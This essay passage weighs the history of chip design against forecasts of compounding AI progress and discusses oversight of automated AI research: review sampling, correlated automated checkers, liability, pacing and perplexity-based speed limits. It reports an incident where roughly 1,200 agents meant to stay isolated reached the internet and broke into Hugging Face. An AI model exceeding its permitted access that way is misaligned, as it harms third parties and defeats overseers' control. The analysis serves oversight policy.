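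However, a thousand copies of one model are less useful than a thousand different researchers if the copies tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. The copies also use chips that could be running experiments, so at some point a company gains more from running another experiment than from adding another AI researcher.

### Can AI take over the judgement?

Chip tools eventually wrote gates and placed components, but people still decided what to build. AI systems are beginning to make some of the equivalent decisions in research. Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher went in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the idea from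 Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. In April 2026, it preferred Mythos Preview's idea 64% of the time.

Anthropic chose those moments because the researcher's decision had room for improvement. At another 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. So a model might be a useful second opinion well before it could replace the researcher, especially if someone can tell which of its suggestions to ignore.

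METR's newer tasks are a harder test of judgement. In one, AI models had to design new evaluations of AI, which is METR's own work. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on coding.

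Anthropic argues that research may need less brilliance than people think. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never develops good research judgement, each person could direct far more work than before. Anthropic also expects that AI may gain this judgement, as it gained other abilities it once lacked, such as explaining why a joke is funny.

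The first part of that argument fits the history of chips, where thousands of modest improvements kept Moore's law going. But it is also consistent with a steady rate of progress, which is what those improvements produced. Growth can accelerate as Anthropic suggests only if the people directing the research don't become the new slow step. That is most likely when an AI system can quickly find out whether a decision was good. A multiplier can be checked within seconds, but a choice between two research programmes may take months of experiments to assess, and the programme not chosen usually remains untested.

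## Does the chip record support forecasts of compounding AI progress?

The chip record gives only limited support to forecasts that AI progress will compound. Computers helped design better computers for decades, with very high returns to research, yet progress stayed steady. But people did essential work throughout, and the most dramatic forecasts concern a time when AI systems have replaced them. Those forecasts have to rely on data about AI software, which so far put progress in that software close to the line between speeding up and slowing down.

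### Estimating r for AI software

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems improve the data and methods for training AI. In the chip technology loop, they design better chips, and in the chip production loop, they help to make more of them. Most forecasts concentrate on software, because manufacturing delays the gains from the other two loops. With AI systems doing all the research and the number of chips fixed, progress in the standard growth model accelerates if r, the returns to research, is above 1.

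Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turn the argument into a simulation with four main inputs: the speed-up when AI first takes over the research, the distance to the limits of software, the losses when many researchers work in parallel, and r. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for several fields of AI, measuring research effort by the number of people who published papers in each field.

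The table shows these estimates and two others, as collected by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Estimate | Technology | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | efficiency of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
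| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | several kinds of software | not given | 1–4 |

All the central values are far below the r of about 5 for chips. The comparison is rough because the chip estimate counts all research spending, while Ho and Whitfill count only people. Most of the ranges also include values below 1, where progress would fade even with full automation.

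These estimates of r could be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers' compute grew rapidly during the years the data cover. Some of the progress credited to researchers' ideas may have come from the extra compute, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make them too low.

### From r to a tenfold speed-up

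Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that an AI model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a day. If AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, those chips could do the daily work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. Doing that much research would also take all the chips that OpenAI uses to serve its customers.

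To estimate how fast progress would accelerate, they average Ho and Whitfill's results, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The growth rate of software quality, A, is then proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of quality makes growth about 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The growth rate rises tenfold after about eight and a half doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take:

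4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make discoveries more than twice as fast, whereas growth models usually assume that λ is at most 1. Lowering λ to 1 and keeping r at about 1.4 lengthens the time to a tenfold speed-up from 17 months to about 23. If r is only 1.07, the speed-up takes more than seven years and 51 doublings, which would make software about two quadrillion times better. Software would probably reach its limits long before then, so an r slightly above 1 is enough for acceleration in principle but not for an explosion.

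### Steps that can't shrink to nothing

These formulas treat progress as continuous, but an AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can help. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls this delay the "generation time" and shows that it matters a great deal.

Suppose software starts with a quality of 1, each generation adds the square of the current quality, and a generation takes six months. Quality goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in two years. This is faster than exponential growth because each generation multiplies quality by more than the last one did. If the same formula ran continuously, quality would become infinite at six months, when the stepped version has only doubled.

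A finite number of steps can only give a finite result, however large the steps are. A growth model can reach a singularity, the point where its output becomes infinite, only if generation times shrink towards zero. Ord thinks this is highly unlikely, since training a new AI model will always take some time. His argument rules out the growth model's most extreme predictions, but it still allows an 1,800-fold improvement in two years.

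Advances in other fields could also speed up software progress. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of sectors in which research in one makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. In this model, several weak feedback loops can accelerate together.

For example, suppose that doubling the quality of software makes software discoveries come 1.74 times as fast. Percentage growth in software quality then slows, because the pace of discovery has less than doubled. If hardware quality also doubles, and this multiplies the pace of software discoveries by a further 1.23, they come 2.14 times as fast overall and percentage growth rises. If hardware research benefits from software in the same way, both fields accelerate, although neither could have done so alone.

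In one paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation spreads fast enough.

### What if the chips run out?

The main objection to a software explosion is that researchers, human or AI, need compute to test their ideas. A production function shows how much this matters:

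effort = [γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the compute available for experiments, L is labour, and γ (gamma) sets the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is high, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing experiments more carefully, rather than waiting for chips as they would when σ is low.

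Suppose γ is 0.5, K and L both start at 1, and AI increases labour 100-fold while compute stays fixed. With easy substitution, say a σ of 2, research effort rises about 30-fold:

(0.5 + 0.5 × √100)² = 30.25

With poor substitution, say a σ of 0.5, it doesn't quite double:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 1.98

This second calculation is Amdahl's law with half the work made 100 times faster. If labour instead rose a million-fold, effort would rise about 250,000-fold with easy substitution but would still not quite double with poor substitution.

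*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what this means for the feedback loop. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r to be above 1, as in the simpler model. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, so an explosion would require new ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

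They tried to measure σ from how much compute per employee OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If the companies responded by using a lot more compute per employee, compute and labour are probably good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6% more compute per employee.

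Another estimate accounts for the possibility that researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful as the leading models grow. If research compute and the largest training run both grow tenfold, a company can still run only the same number of full-size experiments. Counting full-size experiments instead of raw compute gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

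The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and there are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 R&D compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. That ratio is 27 times as high, though the two sources may define research compute differently. A constant error would matter little, but if the ratio changed over time, both values of σ could be wrong.

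Eth and Davidson point out in their paper's summary that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. This helps much more if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a given size than if every useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the biggest model. The dispute is therefore partly about whether AI systems can get better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. If they can, the number of useful experiments per chip would keep rising.

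### Weak links

Tasks that only people can do could also hold research back. Economists study this with weak-link models, in which the tasks that improve least limit total output. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have used one to study AI and economic growth, and Tadepalli applies one to AI research itself.

He objects that the standard growth model lets quantity replace quality without limit. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do only some tasks, and no number of copies can do the rest. If AI can do a share α (alpha) of the tasks, the most research that a fixed human staff can achieve, compared with working alone, is:

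(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and output can rise at most about sixfold. If AI can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370-fold. For progress to keep accelerating, the share of tasks that need people has to keep shrinking.

An explosion requires AI to learn more tasks and also to do more research per chip, which requires more efficient models. If AI only learns more tasks, a fixed number of chips has to cover more work. Tadepalli estimates the returns on each kind of progress separately, and both have to be above 1 for an explosion.

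He calculates the returns for efficiency by dividing the growth rate of AI models' efficiency by that of research staff. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, so the returns are only 1.07. He estimates returns of 3.45 for the range of tasks. This estimate assumes that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, and that software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons. The 60% figure comes from the lengths of 96 of METR's test tasks, which may not represent AI research.

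Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible range for each input, and 49% of them led to an explosion. He warns against treating this as a probability, because it depends on ranges he chose. A firmer result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the draws. A shortage of AI labour may therefore be a tighter limit than the tasks AI can't do. But the model counts only compute for running AI researchers, so it can't be used to answer the objection about experiments.

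### Is designing machines like playing chess?

The computer scientist Ed Felten raised a more basic doubt in a January 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Chess programs had improved in an almost straight line for more than 30 years on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength, even though their computing power and the performance of their algorithms had both grown exponentially. If designing better machines follows the same pattern, a machine that is many times more intelligent would be only slightly better at designing its successor, and growth would hardly be faster than linear. Felten couldn't prove that it does, but he found it very plausible.

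His argument depends on the Elo scale. A lead of 100 Elo points gives a player a 64% chance of winning, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. A lead of 400 points gives odds of about 10 to 1, and 800 points about 100 to 1. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

AI models show a similar pattern. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests, rise by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles. Exponential growth in compute therefore gives linear growth in the score, as Felten would expect. But the index doesn't measure research output, so the important question is how much more research each extra point makes possible.

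Felten also called Moore's law the best historical analogy. He noted that a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement in computing had changed society only gradually. This is a good reason to doubt that faster AI progress would transform everything else just as quickly, but it doesn't show whether AI research itself can accelerate.

### How do the assumptions fit the history of chips?

Chips are a clear counterexample to the idea that a feedback loop with high returns must accelerate. But their steady progress doesn't show that the loop was weak. Suppose computers had provided 90% of the research effort and people 10%, with performance growing at 35% a year and the number of people at 7%. Total effort would have grown by:

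0.1 × 7% + 0.9 × 35% = 32.2%

This gives an r of about 1.09, but growth would still have been steady because the 10% that came from people limited it. If the computers' share is smaller, r is higher. As long as performance grows faster than the number of people, r is above 1 whatever the computers' share. So in this model, replacing the last people would have made progress accelerate. The calculation leaves out factories and physical experiments, which Yudkowsky also had to assume away when he imagined engineers running on their own chips.

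The margin is much smaller for AI software, whose efficiency has grown only slightly faster than the number of people working on it, by Tadepalli's figures. If some inputs stay fixed, r has to be well above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If AI replaced all of that labour while the other inputs and the cost shares stayed fixed, r would have to exceed 3, which is higher than any of the central estimates. If AI labour could easily substitute for the other inputs, labour's share would rise as AI labour became abundant, and the threshold would fall towards 1.

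Chips also had an economic loop like the one in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' model, since sales of better chips paid for more research. If this loop had been the only source of growth in research effort, a 35% improvement in chips would have had to pay for exactly 7% more research each year. A slightly higher or lower figure would have made growth accelerate or fade. Such a balance is unlikely to have lasted half a century by chance, so a good part of the growth in spending probably had other causes, such as a growing world economy.

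Ord's point about generation times fits the chip record well. Better computers didn't make new manufacturing processes arrive more and more often. At TSMC the gap between them grew from about two years to three. AI developers can shorten their training runs, but they may use the time saved to train more capable models, much as chip designers used faster simulation to design larger chips.

The record is less encouraging for forecasts that rely on fast automation. A new design method could take five to seven years to reach production, and processor designers kept starting from RTL for decades. AI has spread much faster through AI companies. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI was doing 26% of the company's R&D work with people giving only broad direction, up from 1% in March.

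### "Bottlenecks always move"

On one reading of the chip record, when one step speeds up, another limits the pace, so automating AI research should also bring large gains without lasting acceleration. The best evidence is how often this happened. Programs took over layout and then gate design, and engineers ended up spending much of their time on verification and debugging. By industry estimates, a designer's output rose 300-fold between 1990 and 2009, while transistor counts kept doubling about every two years. Most of these tools worked very well, but bigger chips and harder manufacturing rules used up the gains.

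AI research has begun to follow the same pattern. At Anthropic, the amount of code rose eightfold while the pace of model improvement roughly doubled, and human review became a bottleneck. The argument is that another bottleneck will replace this one, so showing that AI can remove it would not be enough to refute the argument.

The weakness of this reading is that it treats the speed at which people removed bottlenecks as fixed. Chip companies had a limited number of engineers and planned their research around a shared roadmap, which may have made progress steadier than it had to be. If AI systems can find and remove bottlenecks faster than people can, progress could speed up even as new bottlenecks appear.

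### "The loop was never closed"

On the other reading, steady progress in chips is what the growth model predicts when people remain essential, because slow growth in research staff determines how fast everything else grows. Once AI systems can do a researcher's whole job, better software increases the number of researchers, so this reason for steady growth no longer applies.

Chips are then weak evidence against an explosion. Their high r is even slight evidence for one, because it shows that the returns to research on a technology can stay well above 1 through more than 20 doublings.

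However, nobody has seen a closed loop in any technology, so this reading relies on a model outside the conditions in which it has been tested. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few per cent a year. Replacing people also isn't enough to close the loop if experiments need more chips. Compute would then hold back growth as engineers once did, since a shortage of one input is enough to do so when other inputs are poor substitutes for it.

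This second reading explains the history better because it accounts for both the high returns and the steady growth. But it supports a forecast of explosive growth only if compute doesn't become the scarce input in place of people, and we can't tell from the chip record whether it will.

### Which measurements would help?

The most useful number would be the growth rate of AI software's efficiency. Tadepalli calculates that knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Published estimates range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole development process. If research effort triples every year, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes, these estimates imply an r between 0.4 and 2.1. Companies could narrow the range by publishing the training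 compute of each model since 2024.

AI companies could also publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Almost no public data exist on the last of these. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but OpenAI's statement doesn't establish how large it has become.

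A third measurement is how much research improves with each gain in AI capability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if one extra ECI point raised research productivity by about 15%. To estimate the actual figure, they took the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8:

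4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

A fourfold gain over 16 points averages 9% a point, and fourfold is probably too high. A twofold gain would average only 4%. But the average could hide a recent rise. If productivity grew 1.3-fold over the first eight points and the total gain reached fourfold by the end of the next eight, the recent figure would be 15% a point, right at the threshold. The paper concludes that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

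A short acceleration wouldn't settle the matter either. AI may quickly improve the parts of training that are easiest to check and then have little left to improve there. The Jalapeño kernel that AI brought to 88.94% of its theoretical limit, for instance, can get only about 12% faster. To settle the matter, progress would have to keep accelerating after such gains ran out.

The most direct test of whether compute limits progress would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute, then compare their results. If teams with ten times as much AI labour and the same number of chips made nearly ten times as much progress, compute wouldn't be much of a bottleneck, but it would be if they made hardly any more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests a cheaper approach, which is for companies to ask research managers how much faster they would progress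 with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. These effects are hard to separate in ordinary company data because AI companies have been adding researchers, chips and better models all at once.

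## Where could humans keep oversight of automated AI research?

Nobody can read a modern chip design in full. Chip companies keep control by having people make a few important decisions and having someone other than the author check the rest. AI companies could do something similar at several points in their research, especially when they start using a new model to help build the next one. But a chip company has a reason to keep slow, expensive checks because it pays for most of its own mistakes, and AI companies may have less reason to keep them.

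### How chip companies control what they can't read

People write the specification. Without it, nobody could tell whether a chip was doing the right thing, though it doesn't catch any faults itself. If the specification is wrong, a faulty chip can pass every later check. Companies pay architects to work on it for months because they might otherwise build a working chip that nobody wants.

Most companies have one group of engineers design a chip and another verify it. Designers who misread the specification will probably repeat the mistake in their tests, so the chip will pass. Someone else reading the specification might notice the mistake. Companies pay for the extra engineers because a missed fault can mean having to revise the chip and manufacture it again.

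Engineers use separate programs to check the gates, timing and wiring that design tools produce. Some companies buy the program that checks the gates from a different supplier than the synthesis program, so that one programming error is less likely to affect both. These checks catch mistakes the tools make, but not mistakes that were already in the RTL, the code the synthesis program turns into gates. The checks mostly require computer time and licence fees, which cost much less than paying people to read millions of gates.

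Managers set the criteria for signing off a chip well before the deadline. These include how much of the planned testing the team must finish and how much margin each signal path needs. A team that waits until the end to decide what is good enough will be tempted to accept whatever it has. Fixed criteria can delay a chip, and engineers can still weaken them by granting too many waivers, but someone has to sign each waiver.

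Tape-out also needs approval. By then different teams have checked different things, and in a final review they may find, for example, that the layout is ready but nobody has explained a failure from last week's simulations. Tape-out is a natural place to stop for review because the whole design leaves the company at once and is expensive to change afterwards.

The factory then runs its own checks before making the masks. These catch shapes it can't print reliably, but not mistakes in logic, so it will make a chip that gets 2 + 2 wrong if the layout follows the rules. It runs the checks because a bad layout wastes its machines' time, and it has no reason to overlook a problem just because the designers are late.

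### The nearest points in AI research

Choosing research goals is the part of AI research most like writing a chip specification. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that people still had to give Claude a goal but no longer had to give it a method, and that Claude was still much worse than people at choosing goals. People could keep this job even if they gave up all the others, because it takes little time. But a research goal gives them less control than a chip specification does. A goal such as "make training cheaper" allows many different changes, some of which could make the model less honest or harder to monitor, and nobody can list everything that has to stay the same.

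Managers can also control how much compute goes to automated research. Every experiment and automated researcher needs chips, and managers can count chips without understanding the research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. Deciding what counts is difficult because a company could relabel such work as safety research or product development. Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much than too little, but they ignore activities that use hardly any compute. A fixed limit would also become looser as software improves. If software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, the limit has to fall by 60% a year to keep the same effect.

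Approving a large training run is much like approving tape-out, since it commits a lot of money and months of computing at a set point. But chip designers can test a design before it is manufactured, whereas researchers can't test a model's behaviour until they have at least partly trained it. Before a run, a reviewer can check the code, the data, the security and the plans for monitoring. Developers can also improve a model a great deal with later reinforcement learning, so approval covers less than it does for chips, and a company would need to review those later stages too.

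Starting to use a new model internally is like adopting a new design tool. Chip companies usually try a new tool on old designs before they risk a product on it. For automated research, internal adoption is the most important point for oversight, because the model can then help develop its successors. It is also the point outsiders see least. Chan and colleagues note that existing reporting laws either don't properly cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify what to report.

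Using an AI system internally can also do harm before anyone considers releasing it. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to do cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The decision to release a model resembles the decision to start selling a chip after testing the first samples. Companies already make this decision deliberately, so it would be easy to require approval at that point. But approval at release comes too late to control the research loop, because by then the model may have been helping to build its successor for weeks or months.

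Independent evaluators play a role in AI research similar to that of separate verification engineers in chip design. They can test whether a model cheats or helps with dangerous tasks, but they have no full specification to test it against and depend on the company for access. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic both commissioned and partly redacted the METR study, and describes METR as independent but closely tied to the industry. A chip company's verifiers are even less independent because they are its employees, but they can see the whole design.

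One option is to place evaluators inside AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to it. By November, according to his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. Chan and colleagues compare such arrangements to those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, and of the government office that supervises national banks.

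The chip factory's own checks are the hardest to copy in AI research. The nearest equivalent to the factory is a data centre, and Chan and colleagues suggest working with data centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research jobs. But an operator would have to work out what a program is for, which is harder than checking shapes against fixed rules, as a chip factory does. An operator owned by the AI company would also have the same deadlines as the researchers.

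### Reading an eighth of the work

Suppose a team produces 100 changes to its research code a week, and its reviewers read all of them. One change in a hundred contains a serious fault, and reviewers notice 80% of the faults in the changes they read, so an average of 0.2 faults a week get through. AI then raises output to 800 changes a week with the same fault rate, but the reviewers can still read only 100.

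The number of faults that get through is:

missed faults = F × (1 − c × s)

F is the number of faults per week, currently 8. The catch rate, c, is 0.8, and s is the share of faults in the changes people read.

If reviewers choose changes at random, they read an eighth of the faults. They then miss 7.2 a week, 36 times as many as before:

8 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.125) = 7.2

Reviewers can do better by focusing on the changes that could do the most harm. Suppose 80 of the 800 changes affect training, evaluation or security, and half of the serious faults are in those 80. If reviewers read all 80 and another 20 chosen at random from the rest, they miss about 4.7 faults a week.

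Reviewing the 20 random changes catches very few faults, but it tests whether the team has misjudged which changes are risky. With four faults among the other 720 changes, the reviewers have about a 9% chance of finding one in any given week, but about a 90% chance over half a year. A team that drops the random sample to save time may never find out that its list of risky changes is incomplete.

Even if selection were perfect, so that every fault was in the 100 changes people read, reviewers would miss 1.6 faults a week, eight times as many as before. They would have to catch 97.5% of the faults to get back to 0.2. It would be more realistic to have software remove most of the faults first, as chip companies do, so that people can concentrate on the questions software can't settle.

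### When the checker makes the same mistakes

An automated reviewer helps much less if it has the same blind spots as the system that wrote the code. Suppose one check misses 10% of faults. If a second check is equally good and independent, both together miss only 1%. But if 60% of the faults that the first one misses are of a kind that neither can see, both together miss 6.4%:

10% × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 6.4%

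A third check with the same blind spot could not bring this below 6%. Chip designers address the problem by using different kinds of checks, such as simulation together with proof, or a reference model that someone else wrote earlier. AI companies can similarly combine models from different developers with ordinary tests and human readers. However, the models may still share blind spots, because they may have learned from much of the same text. Chan and colleagues call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem.

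### Who pays for a fault?

Intel paid $475 million for the Pentium's division fault. An AI company may pay only a small part of the harm it causes, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. As with extra checks on a chip, a company gains from more testing only if its own expected saving exceeds the cost of the delay. For society as a whole, the harm to other people counts too, so testing is worthwhile if:

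Δp × (C + H) > D

Here Δp is how much the test reduces the chance of an accident, C is what the accident would cost the company, H is the harm to everyone else, and D is the cost of the delay. Suppose a month of testing costs a company $1 billion in lost business and makes a serious accident one percentage point less likely. If the accident would cost the company $20 billion, testing saves the company $200 million on average, which is less than the delay costs, so the company has no financial reason to wait. If the accident would also cost other people $200 billion, testing saves $2.2 billion on average in total, which is more than the delay costs.

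Making companies liable for the harm they cause gives them more reason to prevent it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz agrees, but neither thinks liability is enough. A court can't collect more than a company owns, and it can act only after the harm has happened. For very large accidents, somebody has to be able to stop the company beforehand.

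### Will companies keep a slow step?

Competition also pushes companies to remove checks. Chip companies face this pressure too, which is partly why some plan for several respins. An AI company that adds a month of testing when its competitors don't may fall behind them.

Amodei believes competition can also work the other way, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but objects that Anthropic's lead also encourages its rivals to go faster. Recruitment seems most likely to spread practices that are easy to see and put little burden on a company, but a long delay before using a new model is burdensome and hard to see.

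Automation may also remove a slow step. Human code review gives people time to notice problems, but Claude already reads every proposed change at Anthropic, so that time may not last. A company that relies on slow steps for safety could lose that protection when it automates them.

The history of chips is more encouraging here. Designers stopped reading designs gate by gate but kept control of the chip, because somebody could still refuse to go ahead based on evidence that didn't come from the tool that did the work. In AI research, this check could become a formality. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise they need to find problems. A manager could still refuse a training run, but would have no good basis for deciding if the only evidence was a summary written by the AI that proposed it.

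### Making automation visible

Outsiders can't step in at any of these points unless they know what companies are doing. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues, including OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, called for governments to require standard reports from companies. Companies would disclose how much of their research is done by AI and how fast their algorithms are improving. They would also explain how they decide to use new systems more widely inside the company, and report incidents involving those systems.

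The paper also recommends that governments consider having outsiders evaluate AI systems before companies use them internally. It suggests pacing development, for example by limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period, and running some automated research on networks with no outside connection. The rules would apply mainly to companies whose systems are best at AI research.

Reporting is a modest request, and it would help whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming, because the data would show how strong the feedback loop is. But reporting doesn't stop research, and Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare stronger powers in advance because progress might become too fast for normal lawmaking. They recognize that a government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except its favourite.

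### Slowing down or pausing

Anthropic argued in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. It said it would expect to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. An agreement would have to cover well-funded companies in several countries and specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Verification would be difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. It would also matter a lot, since a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Arms control treaties have solved similar problems, but it took decades.

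Anthropic thinks a single company could pause immediately but would achieve much less, mainly changing who was in front. Amodei went further in November, writing that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". That makes a pause sound unlikely in practice, though it doesn't quite contradict the June position, which was about having the option to pause. Amodei prefers what he and others call pacing.

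*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability get developed. It was a response to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing. Amodei joined the call in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up.

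Dario Amodei's November essay proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Anthropic also adopted a small speed limit of its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

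The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he describes a case in which self-improving AI needs six more generations to become far more capable. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add only 84 days.

How much this matters depends on how fast the generations arrive. Suppose the first of six generations would take 90 days without a wait, and each later one half as long as the one before. All six would take 177 days. Adding the 14-day wait to each would stretch this to 261 days, and a 75-day wait would stretch it to 627. The sixth generation would take less than three days without a wait, but about 17 with the 14-day wait. A fixed wait therefore has little effect at today's pace, but it would keep later generations from becoming shorter than the wait itself. The real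 delay would be smaller than in this example because older models could continue the research while the newest one was held back.

The wait is still useful as a trial because it makes a company separate the end of training from the start of internal use. It would be much more useful if evaluators tested the model during that time and could extend the wait when they found a problem. A wait that always ends on the fifteenth day delays internal use without requiring anyone to approve it.

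Lifland (2026) objects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a slowdown in one country can't be long enough. He thinks getting the risk very low will take many years, and the US lead over China is much shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but puts more trust in careful development at home. They disagree mostly about how hard it will be to make very capable AI safe, which can't be settled from the history of chips.

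### What should a speed limit measure?

A speed limit needs something to measure. In November Pachocki proposed perplexity, which is another way to express pretraining loss:

perplexity = 2^loss

A loss of 3 bits means a perplexity of 8, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Of these proposals, this is the closest to a chip company's sign-off criteria, because developers would set the condition before they knew whether they could meet it.

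Kaplan replied in December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He says he wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He thinks loss is useful for this, but that a complete system would have to compensate for its drawbacks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, explains two of the problems Anthropic raised. Companies would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. For example, a limit on loss would have missed the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o3, because their pretraining losses were roughly the same.

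Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game a perplexity limit. For example, they could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be good, especially alongside other measures.

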